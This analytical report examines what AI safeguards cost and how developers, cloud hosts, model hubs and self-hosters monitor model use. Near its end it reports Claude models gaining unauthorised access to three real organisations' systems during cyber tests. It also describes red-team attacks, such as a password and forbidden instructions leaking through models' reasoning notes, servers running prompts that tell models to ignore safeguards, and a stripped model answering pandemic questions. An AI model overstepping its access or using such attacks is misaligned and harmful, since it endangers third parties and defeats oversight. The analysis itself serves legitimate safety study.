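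In this example, 590 honest people still get no help. Anthropic accepted a similar drawback when it launched Fable 5. It wrote that it had prioritized releasing the model safely and soon over making its safeguards precise, so most requests about biology and chemistry went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A biology student therefore got a weaker model than a history student with the same subscription. The company reports fewer mistaken blocks for Fable 5.1 than at Fable 5's launch, but still expects to block some harmless work.

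Vetting does not stop a criminal from stealing a trusted customer's account, or an employee of a vetted laboratory from misusing its access. A company that can check only a limited number of applicants will probably favour established institutions over independent researchers. The extra freedom given to vetted customers also makes their accounts more valuable to attackers, so the company has to spend more on protecting and monitoring them.

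Anthropic has replaced some of the filtering with identity checks for Mythos 5.1 and keeps the same 30-day records, so the model isn't simply a neglected copy of a well-protected one. Whether the two versions are equally safe depends on how good the vetting is, which is much harder for outsiders to test than a classifier. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same per token, so their prices don't help answer that question.

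OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. It judged Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

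The app itself makes a smaller difference. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its own chat service, because the service gives the model safety instructions before each conversation starts. A company that builds on the API writes its own instructions and may leave out such guidance. Adding a page of instructions costs very little, so some unevenness between deployments probably reflects inattention more than expense.

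### What classifiers cost

Anthropic has published the clearest figures on how much compute a safeguard uses. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, raised the compute needed to run a model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor adds about 1%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they reduced the compute their classifiers need. The original system judged questions and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer in a code that made sense only next to the question. The team replaced it with a single classifier that reads both together, which worked better but used about 50% more compute.

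The team then added a first-stage classifier that uses about a third as much compute per conversation as the existing one. It reads every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total, to the existing classifier. If the existing classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, screening 100 conversations now takes about 43 units (33 for the first stage and 10 for the second) instead of 100. Together with other technical improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4.

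Probes reduced the computing needed the most. A probe is a small calculation on the internal signals that the main model already produces as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computing. Using probes as the first stage cut the total to about one fortieth of what the single classifier needed. The published figures are consistent, since one and a half times 23.7% is about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%.

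A probe needs access to the main model's internal signals, so only whoever runs that model can use one. An independent host could train a probe for an open-weight model. Most companies that build products reach a model through an API, so they cannot use this cheapest form of screening and would have to pay for a separate classifier.

Mistaken blocks fell too. The first system increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month's trial. That would be about 500 blocked requests per million instead of 3,800.

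These figures leave out much of what a safeguard costs. The 1% covers computing for each request, but not the researchers who developed the classifiers or the staff who investigate flagged accounts. It also excludes testing, in which attackers recruited by the team spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, about a year's work for one person. Anthropic calculated the 1% for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, and the share could differ for newer models.

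The figures also apply only to weapons of mass destruction, where few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help. Fable 5's broader safeguards, which also cover cybersecurity and most of biology, took effect in just under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocks were correct. Still, the burden on legitimate users appears to grow quickly when a company protects against risks that overlap with ordinary work.

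OpenAI's figure of up to 16% of computing for safety reasoning covers a system that reasons about many kinds of content, while Anthropic's figure covers a filter for one group of weapons. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI spends sixteen times as much as Anthropic. A filter that uses less computing can also be the result of more research, so investment may be rising even when the share of computing falls.

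### Staff figures

Anthropic also disclosed that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It disclosed this after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, incidents that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed on August 31. The engineers moved during an earlier security drive, so the move was not a response to that post's findings.

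The figure of 150 engineers leaves out how long they stayed and what share of the engineering staff they made up, and it combines the three kinds of work. Making the service crash less often is reliability work, which paying customers would demand anyway. Security work protects the company's own systems and weights, and only part of it helps prevent customers from misusing a model.

If each of the 150 engineers cost $400,000 a year and the move lasted three months (both figures are assumptions), it would have cost about $15 million, less than 0.2% of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The real cost may have been higher, because the engineers stopped building products that bring in revenue.

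OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July to prevent misuse of its models for weapons, cybercrime and fraud. This is weak evidence even of hiring. Without knowing how many specialists the company already had, or how fast the rest of its staff was growing, readers can't tell whether safety's share of the workforce rose or fell.

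Some of the safety work has also moved outside Anthropic, so it will not appear in the company's staff numbers. According to eSecurity Planet, organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now use isolated systems without internet access by default, check the isolation before every test and monitor the model throughout.

### Guidance for open-weight releases

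Open-weight developers have published less about their safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, contrasts OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss with later releases by DeepSeek and Alibaba. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, both companies published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, though they may have done such tests privately. *Beyond the Binary* noted in July 2025 that Meta had published an assessment framework but had not published an assessment of its most advanced open-weight models against it.

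The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, is the most detailed attempt to fill this gap. It came out after the Future of Life Institute had finished collecting evidence. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after a skilled team modified it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The greater the danger from the first three, the more resilient society must be before a release is acceptable.

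They then sort possible releases into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if others remove the safeguards or train the model for harm.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, and the risk is tolerable only if both the developer and the hosting platforms take precautions.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend or postpone the release.

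The framework leaves identity checks and monitoring after a release to model hubs, hosts and deployers. This follows from how open weights work, but it also suits Z.ai, since a developer pays nothing for checks that a hub carries out. Tse and colleagues cannot make the hubs accept the work.

The zones also leave the developer a great deal of discretion. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each of the four factors, and gives no formula for combining them, so two developers with the same results could place similar models in different zones. Because the framework is guidance for the field, Z.ai's part in writing it doesn't by itself commit the company to a budget or a minimum amount of testing.

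Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of the staged approach. Z.ai described the model's release in an August 2026 statement. Under the framework, full publication belongs in the green zone, so Z.ai should have concluded that even a modified GLM-5.3 would pose an acceptable risk. The framework doesn't state which zone the model fell into or what the partners found.

Staging a release takes time and some vetting by the developer. It can also bring in money, because nobody else can sell access to the model until the weights are public. For a while, Z.ai may therefore have had both safety and commercial reasons to hold back the weights. A developer whose rivals were about to publish a similar model would lose more by waiting.

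Tse and colleagues take two points from *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026. Defenders can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own systems when they look for flaws or respond to an attack, and a gradual release lets developers and defenders watch how people use a model before access widens. Both points favour giving defenders early access, which costs far less than making safeguards that survive tampering. The benefit depends on what defenders can fix before everyone else gets the weights.

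### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index tries to turn such scattered disclosures into comparable grades. Its summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and test results and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

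| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | D− |
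| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− |

One objection to the index is that it rewards companies for disclosing their work as well as for doing it. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, including one on whether the company engaged with the institute's own survey. The five companies that returned the survey hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but a company that does good work without disclosing it will still score badly.

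Leaving out the information-sharing grades and averaging the letter grades in the other five areas changes the order of only two developers, Z.ai and Alibaba. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the reviewers also relied on published documents when they graded risk assessment, governance and the frameworks.

The grades for current harms are more informative, since that area includes four sets of benchmark results alongside topics such as privacy and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not published a framework, each earned a C− there, while Meta and xAI, which had, earned a D− and an F. Evidently, a company can publish a framework without having a well-behaved model, and vice versa.

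The index also gives each company only one set of grades, so it can't show whether a company protects its own app better than its API or the copies that others run. One indicator covers whether companies protect safeguards from fine-tuning, but it is a small part of the total.

### Why policies reveal little about spending

A framework describes what a company intends to do, but seldom how much it will spend. Anthropic's policy makes one officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but it specifies no amount, and the company decides what is sufficient. Two companies could publish the same framework and assign very different numbers of people to carry it out.

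Companies can also change their frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It replaced that promise in February 2026 and had issued four more versions of the policy by July 8. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause.

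Anthropic's stated reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The policy may be sensible, but it makes safety effort depend on what rivals do. Readers can't tell from the text how much protection Anthropic would provide in a close race.

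Outsiders have few ways to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic plans to commission a review about once a year, but the reviewer will examine only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

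Published frameworks can also understate safety work. Alibaba has not published one, but the institute found that it divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. But approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union give companies a reason to publish fuller documents, so a longer framework may reflect more work by lawyers and no change in the engineering budget.

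System cards are somewhat better evidence because they describe a product that people can use. An outside tester can send Fable 5.1 a dangerous request and see whether the classifiers block it, but can't check the safeguards on Anthropic's internal tools or find out what the company spends on either set of safeguards.

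## What hosts, model hubs and self-hosted servers do

Developers' frameworks contain little about copies of a model that other companies run. The large cloud companies' documentation is more useful, because business customers want to know before signing a contract who can read their data. It sets out the rules for monitoring, but not how well the monitoring works or what it costs. The companies also revise it often.

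### Closed-weight models in the large clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, resells models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS runs the models in its own accounts, which it says the developers cannot access. A developer therefore has to rely on AWS to look for misuse of its models on Bedrock.

Until June 2026, AWS used only automated systems to detect abuse on Amazon Bedrock. The early June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that AWS might run classifiers on requests and answers and might share the resulting statistics with developers. AWS did not store the requests, and none of its staff read them.

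Anthropic's 30-day record-keeping rule for Claude Fable 5 changed this. Customers who wanted the model at launch turned on a setting that let AWS pass their requests and answers to Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) noted that some teams had chosen Bedrock because their data would stay there. According to AWS's *Data retention*, by October AWS no longer shared this content with any developer. It kept the records itself, and its own staff did any human review.

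Bedrock customers set the maximum data retention they will accept, and each model has a minimum. If a customer's maximum is below the minimum for Fable 5, Bedrock rejects the request. With Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, AWS keeps nothing even if the customer would allow it. AWS states that it reviews content "only for models whose provider requires human review".

AWS similarly monitors OpenAI's closed-weight and open-weight models differently on Bedrock. A later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing flagged traffic from the closed-weight models for up to 30 days. It exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models, although AWS may still run general automated checks on them and can suspend a customer's account. The gpt-oss models are less capable, which could justify some of the difference.

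A developer can withdraw a model from a reseller's platform. InfoQ reported that three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on Bedrock, Anthropic cited a US export-control directive and asked AWS to cut off all users of both. Other models stayed available.

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's closed-weight models itself and says that OpenAI can't see customers' prompts or the models' answers. Filters check both in real time. A separate system looks for repeated abuse and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review. Other AI models review the sample first, followed by Microsoft employees if necessary.

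Any customer can change how severe content must be before the filters block it. Turning the filters partly or fully off requires approval, and only customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply. These customers can also ask Microsoft to stop storing prompts for human review. Automated review may continue, but Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without people. The customers with the lightest monitoring are therefore the ones Microsoft knows best. This arrangement is better suited to the risk of anonymous criminals than to the risk of someone using an approved customer's stolen password.

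Claude models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, work differently. Customers pay through an Azure account, but Microsoft states that Anthropic runs the models and processes the data. An earlier Microsoft description divided the work the same way, with Microsoft supplying the connection and billing. Automated safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety team, according to a second report by InfoQ (2026). Anthropic is therefore the host in practice and does most of the monitoring it would do for its own API.

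Azure customers can also run a model from the catalogue on dedicated machines that they manage themselves. This option is therefore closer to self-hosting than to the resale of Claude or GPT.

Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes three levels of monitoring. For most of its own models, Google uses classifiers to look for abuse and may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days for staff to review. Customers with a master agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt from this storage by default.

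The second level covers a version of Gemini 4 Argon that Google labels "Cyber Permissive". Google may log everything for up to 30 days, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's own environment and has no right to read them if the customer has a master agreement.

The strictest level applies to other companies' models, including Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol. Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs. A customer can avoid this only if the developer agrees.

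| Service and model | Who looks for abuse | What the host or developer stores | What the customer can switch off | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS | Everything, up to 30 days | Storage, if Anthropic approves | No prompts or answers |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed-weight models | AWS | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Storage, for eligible customers | No prompts or answers |
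| Bedrock, gpt-oss | AWS may run general checks | No model-specific storage | No such storage to switch off | No prompts or answers |
| Azure, OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Samples that may need human review | Filters and human review, with approval | No prompts or answers |
| Azure, Claude | Anthropic | Everything for Fable 5, up to 30 days | Storage, if Anthropic approves | Anthropic processes all of it |
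| Google, most Gemini models | Google | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Storage is off by default under a master agreement | Google is the developer |
| Google, Claude Fable and GPT Astra | Google and the developer | Everything, up to 30 days | Logging, if the developer approves | Results of automated tools; rules on raw data conflict for Fable 5 |

The conflict in the last row concerns Fable 5. Google's documentation requires customers to share their data with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data will stay in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools examine records that Google continues to store. But Google Cloud also describes a feature that shares logs with certain developers, and one company may not have updated its text, so a customer would have to ask where the data goes.

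These arrangements suggest that developers, more than hosts, decide how closely a cloud provider monitors the use of a closed-weight model. AWS reviews content when a developer demands it, and Google stores a larger share of the traffic to OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models than to most of its own. Such demands work because the developer can withhold the model, which nobody can do with an open-weight model once the host has a copy.

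### Customers who don't want monitoring

Filtering affects privacy less than record-keeping does, because a filter can check a request without storing it. A host can therefore promise to store nothing and still block obvious abuse. But such a filter can miss attacks spread over many requests, which Anthropic's records are meant to catch. In one attack that Anthropic describes, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one will get through. A filter that stores nothing checks each attempt without reference to the earlier ones.

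Many business customers object to the records anyway. Microsoft, which sells Claude, limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 in June 2026 while its lawyers studied the storage rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cites Reuters and The Verge. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* describes a worry about how much sensitive company data should remain open to review. InfoQ also quotes an anonymous consultant on an internet forum, who says a client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Azure because of how the service handles data. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with what Microsoft did.

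Anthropic responded in September with a compromise for large customers, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The records will stay in storage the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated systems will search the records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or the use of stolen passwords, and send any warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The company says it designed the system with more than 100 customers and that its discussions included every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

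The compromise also divides the cost. Anthropic does not charge for the monitoring, the customer pays its cloud company for storage, and the customer's own staff investigate the warnings. Large banks already have staff for this, but a small company would have to hire them or leave the warnings unread.

The arrangement probably works best against outsiders. A bank has a strong reason to investigate a criminal using its account, but less reason to tell Anthropic that an employee has misused the model. It is unclear from the announcement when, if ever, a customer would have to report such misuse. The risk seems modest for a regulated bank, but it would grow if Anthropic offered the same terms to companies it knew less well.

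Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no stored records. On Bedrock, AWS ends this exemption on December 31, 2026. Anthropic considered the model too risky to run without records, yet some of the model's largest users have been able to do so for several months. Anthropic evidently judged either that these customers were unlikely to cause harm or that losing them would cost too much. Its announcement is consistent with either explanation.

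### What developers require of companies that build products

Cloud providers monitor the company that pays for the model, and that company's users are a step further away. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has argued that developers neglect these users. Its *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (2024) pointed out that much of the industry's expected growth and profit came from other companies' products, where safety requirements were weakest.

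The Center for American Progress then reviewed the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* concludes that none of the six had made the changes the think tank recommended. The review is undated but cites a document from September 16, 2024, so its findings describe policies from about two years ago. It covers only what the companies published, so it can't show how they treated individual customers in private.

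Its example is My AI, a chatbot in the Snapchat app that used OpenAI's technology. Users could report a harmful answer from ChatGPT to OpenAI, but they reported one from My AI to Snapchat, and OpenAI didn't require Snapchat to pass the report on. A deployer that was breaking the developer's rules had no incentive to pass reports on, so the developer might never find out.

All six companies offered tools for filtering harmful content, at least three of them for free, but deployers could usually leave the tools off. Only Microsoft reviewed customers before letting them weaken its abuse monitoring. *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*, a summary by the think tank Center for American Progress, lists four priorities: a way for users to report problems, filtering tools, regular public reports on violations, and clearer instructions for deployers.

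Microsoft is no longer the only host that requires approval. By late 2026, Bedrock and Google Cloud customers also needed permission to use the most capable Claude models without stored records. But these newer rules mainly cover cyberattacks, weapons and stolen accounts. They don't give a Snapchat user a way to contact the developer, and the cloud documents don't require deployers to forward complaints. Developers have tightened control over the risks that worry them most, which aren't necessarily the ones an ordinary chatbot user is likely to meet.

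Much of the remaining work falls on deployers. AWS makes customers responsible for what their users type and what the model writes back. In a post on its security blog, AWS suggests that customers add their own systems to catch problematic requests. AWS also acknowledges that built-in safeguards can get in the way of police analysts who read threats, or health workers who process notes about people in crisis. Deployers in these fields would pay for the safeguards as part of the model's price, then pay for the work of getting around them.

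### Hosts that sell the same open-weight model

No developer supervises independent hosts such as Together AI. Customers can compare these hosts on price and speed within minutes, but comparing their safeguards is much harder. A host's terms of service list what it prohibits, but finding out what it blocks requires testing, and finding out how often it closes accounts requires inside information. The cleanest test would send the same harmful requests to the same weights on several hosts, with a self-hosted copy for comparison.

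The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned Superagent to conduct *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Superagent tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 through their developers' own APIs and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra through Together AI. It used Claude Opus 4.8, through Anthropic's API, as the closed-weight comparison. Superagent added no safeguards of its own when sending requests.

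On standard public tests, Kimi and Nemotron scored within 1.4 points of Claude's 95 out of 100, and DeepSeek scored 79. Superagent then let an AI agent invent new attacks and learn from its failures. It confirmed 6 weaknesses in 60 attempts on Claude, 27 in 64 on Kimi, 31 in 63 on Nemotron and 40 in 63 on DeepSeek.

Many of the failures occurred in the models' reasoning, the working notes that some models write before they answer. In one attack, the tester gave DeepSeek a secret password and told it never to reveal it in its final answer. An attacker posing as an engineer then asked the model to compare the password with a new one and reply only that the check was complete. DeepSeek did so, but its notes, which the API returned with the answer, contained the whole password. Nemotron refused to give instructions for making a forbidden substance, but worked through them in its notes.

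A host could do something about this without changing the weights, by screening the notes or withholding them from the customer. But screening takes more computing, and software developers like to see the notes when working out why a model made a mistake.

Superagent suspects that Claude did better because Anthropic adds safeguards around it, but it did not test this. Each model ran on only one service, so the results can't show whether a weakness came from the model or the host. There were also few adaptive attacks, and they differed for every model. Ubicloud has a commercial interest in the subject, and the post promotes an added layer of safeguards as the remedy.

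The study contains one small piece of direct evidence about hosts. Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, blocked three requests before they reached the model, so its API has at least some screening. Superagent reports no such blocks by DeepSeek or Together AI in the standard tests. Either company may have no filters, or may have filters that these requests didn't trigger.

Competition gives an independent host good reasons to keep its safeguards light. Suppose a hypothetical host charges $1.00 for a million tokens and spends 90 cents producing them. A classifier that adds 5% to its costs would take 4.5 cents, nearly half of the profit. That is far more than the host would lose if mistaken blocks drove away one customer in twenty, which would reduce profit by only 5%. A probe that adds 1% to costs would take only 9% of the profit. Cheap screening could therefore make a bigger difference to independent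 hosts than to a developer with large profit margins.

Screening by one host also does little good if others don't screen, because a person it refuses can get the same model from another host, often at a similar price. If a request comes through a router such as OpenRouter, the host may not know who wrote it, which makes a ban harder to enforce.

Hosts also have reasons to invest in safety. Anthropic found that large customers wanted better monitoring of AI agents, provided that they controlled the data, and a host could sell this as a security product. Enterprise buyers may also ask about safeguards before signing a contract, and a host known for being popular with criminals could lose them. The threat of legal liability, which a later section covers, is another reason to invest. These pressures are stronger for a host with large corporate clients than for one that sells cheap tokens to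 anyone with a credit card.

A developer that owns a model's weights can more easily insist on monitoring. Amazon lets customers build their own versions of its Nova models and run them on SageMaker, its service for training and running models. It reserves the right to run its abuse classifiers on those versions too, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. The developer of an open-weight model can ask hosts to monitor use, but hosts can refuse unless the licence requires it.

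### Licences and model hubs

Most leading open models have licences that allow almost any use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the licences of 500 such models and found that 61.4% were permissive, most often Apache 2.0. Another 17.8% of the models had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, a further 3.4%, had such rules in a separate policy. In total, only about a fifth of the models came with these restrictions.

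Some developers leave use restrictions out of their licences on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that forbid use in particular fields. A developer that wants to forbid weapons research has to write its own licence instead of using a standard open-source one.

Others doubt that licence restrictions work. The Japanese LLM-jp project released its models under Apache 2.0, and argues in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) that people who intend to misuse a model may not comply with its licence, while responsible users have to work within its limits. This argument is persuasive for anonymous criminals but less so for hosts, which are registered businesses with something to lose. A licence that required hosts to screen requests would at least apply to the organisations best placed to do it, though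 the developer would still have to notice violations and pay to enforce the terms.

Restrictions can also get lost as people modify a model. Someone who fine-tunes a restricted model may upload the result with a permissive licence label, and the next user will see only that label. Whether the original terms still bind that user depends partly on whether copyright protects model weights, since open-source licences are copyright licences.

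Model hubs can check what people upload. Partnership on AI gives the example of models adapted to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The original developer can keep sexual material out of the training data, the hub can remove the adapted model, and app makers can detect and report the images. If only the hub acts, copies already downloaded will still work.

A hub can easily spot some of these models by their names and descriptions, but a text model that has only lost its refusals looks like any other until the hub runs it. The hub could send each upload a fixed set of harmful requests and record how many the model answers, much as Dombrowski and colleagues did to measure compliance. If each check cost one dollar, checking the 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen would cost $150,000. A successful company could afford that, but it would then have to decide what to do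 with the results. Banning every model without refusals would also obstruct research like FAR.AI's, which used a jailbroken model to draft its test requests.

Hubs have commercial reasons to be cautious about removing models. Developers and hobbyists go to the hub with the largest collection, and uploaders can move to a competitor if a hub removes their models.

### Self-hosted servers on the open internet

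Once a model file has been downloaded from a hub, outsiders can observe it only by looking for computers that accept requests from anyone on the internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, did this with Censys, which continually scans the internet. They looked for computers running Ollama, a free program that runs language models on a person's own computer. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet.

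SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. This total is cumulative, not a count of servers online at once. The scanners saw 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 servers (13%) accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. The Hacker News (2026), which covered the findings in January, puts China's share of the servers at a little over 30%.

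Even the core may be hard to count exactly. Home internet addresses often change, so scanners could count one computer several times if they relied on addresses to tell servers apart. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, which is undated, identified only 10,600 servers with high confidence. A shorter observation period, an earlier date or a stricter definition could each explain the smaller number.

Most of the servers ran fairly modest models. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all well behind the frontier by 2026, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Of the model formats the scanners recorded, 72% were compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which lets a model fit on cheaper hardware. These models would be of little use for designing a weapon but good enough to write spam or phishing emails.

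About 48% of the servers reported that their models could call tools, such as by running programs or exchanging data with other systems. A stranger who finds such a server might be able to do more than generate text. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, especially where the operator has set no password. But the server's report shows only that the model supports tools, and the operator may never have connected any.

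At least 201 servers, about one in 900, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The scanners could read only instructions that the servers revealed, and they would have missed models whose owners had removed refusals by fine-tuning, since those models need no special instructions. Telling a model to ignore its safeguards also doesn't always work, so this count can't be used to estimate how many self-hosted models lack protection.

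The scan also can't find servers behind a firewall, which is where a careful company or criminal would put one. SentinelLABS attributes most of the "activity" to the core servers, meaning that the scanners detected them most often. The scan doesn't show whether anybody used them, or for what.

Because Ollama is closed to outsiders by default, many of these operators probably exposed their servers by mistake or for convenience. The missing protection would have cost them almost nothing, unlike the classifiers that some hosts have to pay for, so better defaults or a clear warning might help more than a subsidy.

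A lack of protection also costs the operator money, because an attacker who uses the server gets the output for free while the operator pays for the electricity and hardware. If the server is in a private home, the attacker's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household, which helps the attacker get past systems that block bots.

Few people can stop this. About 32% of the servers were in the large clouds, where the cloud company can shut down a machine if someone reports it. Between 32% and 56%, depending on how SentinelLABS classified the networks, were on home and telecom connections, where no comparable company controls the machine. The scanners couldn't determine the network type for 16% to 19% of the servers, so a security team that found one of these being misused might not know whom to call.

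## Incidents in thinly protected deployments

The owner of an exposed server bears the consequences of the mistake, but a company that builds a product on another company's model, or tests a model with its safeguards switched off, can harm people who had no part in the decision.

### A teddy bear built on a commercial model

Kumma is a talking teddy bear that FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold as a companion for children. OpenAI supplied the language model. In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer group, published tests of four children's toys, including Kumma. The bear told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) adds that the bear explained how to light the matches and talked at length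 about sex when researchers prompted it. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go.

An adult who asks where to find matches is probably harmless, so there is little reason for a general-purpose filter to block the question. But FoloToy knew its users were children. It could have given the model stricter instructions, added a filter suited to children, or tested the bear by talking to it, as PIRG did, before selling it. OpenAI could have required such a test before letting a toymaker use its model.

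OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. It told Fox Business that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer using its API, and that it monitors and enforces them (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). But the suspension came after PIRG's report, so OpenAI's monitoring had apparently not led it to act sooner.

Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then temporarily stopped selling all its products while it did a safety audit. OpenAI lost FoloToy's fees, but keeping FoloToy as a customer might have cost more, because OpenAI was entering a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers. PIRG paid for the testing that neither company had done well enough. It welcomed the response but pointed out that AI toys remain almost unregulated, and a consumer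 group can test only a few of them.

### Misuse that no supplier can cut off

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because the company's toy bear depended on OpenAI's service. Nobody can cut off a person who downloads an open-weight image model and uses it to make sexual images of real people, the kind of abuse that Partnership on AI describes. The abuser runs the model at home and could add a filter, but doesn't want to. The person in the pictures suffers most of the harm and has no contract with the developer, the hub or whoever adapted the model.

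*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit. Yoon took a Chinese open-weight text model whose safeguards had been removed, told it that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make a dangerous virus. The model answered, which shows that the refusals were gone, though a model can comply and still give useless advice.

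### Why testers switch safeguards off

A developer tests a model's hacking skills partly to decide how much protection it needs. If classifiers block the model during the test, the developer learns little about what an attacker who got past them could do. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run such tests without the classifiers that protect their public products.

Evaluators also have to give the model something to attack, so they build an imitation network inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and tell the model to break into it. Because the exercise involves harmful behaviour, it has to be isolated from real systems. Evaluators can still watch the model closely, because a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't change what the model is able to do. Several of the failures in 2026 involved poor monitoring as well as poor isolation.

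### Two developers and one contractor

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs. The evaluation company Irregular had provided the test environments. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

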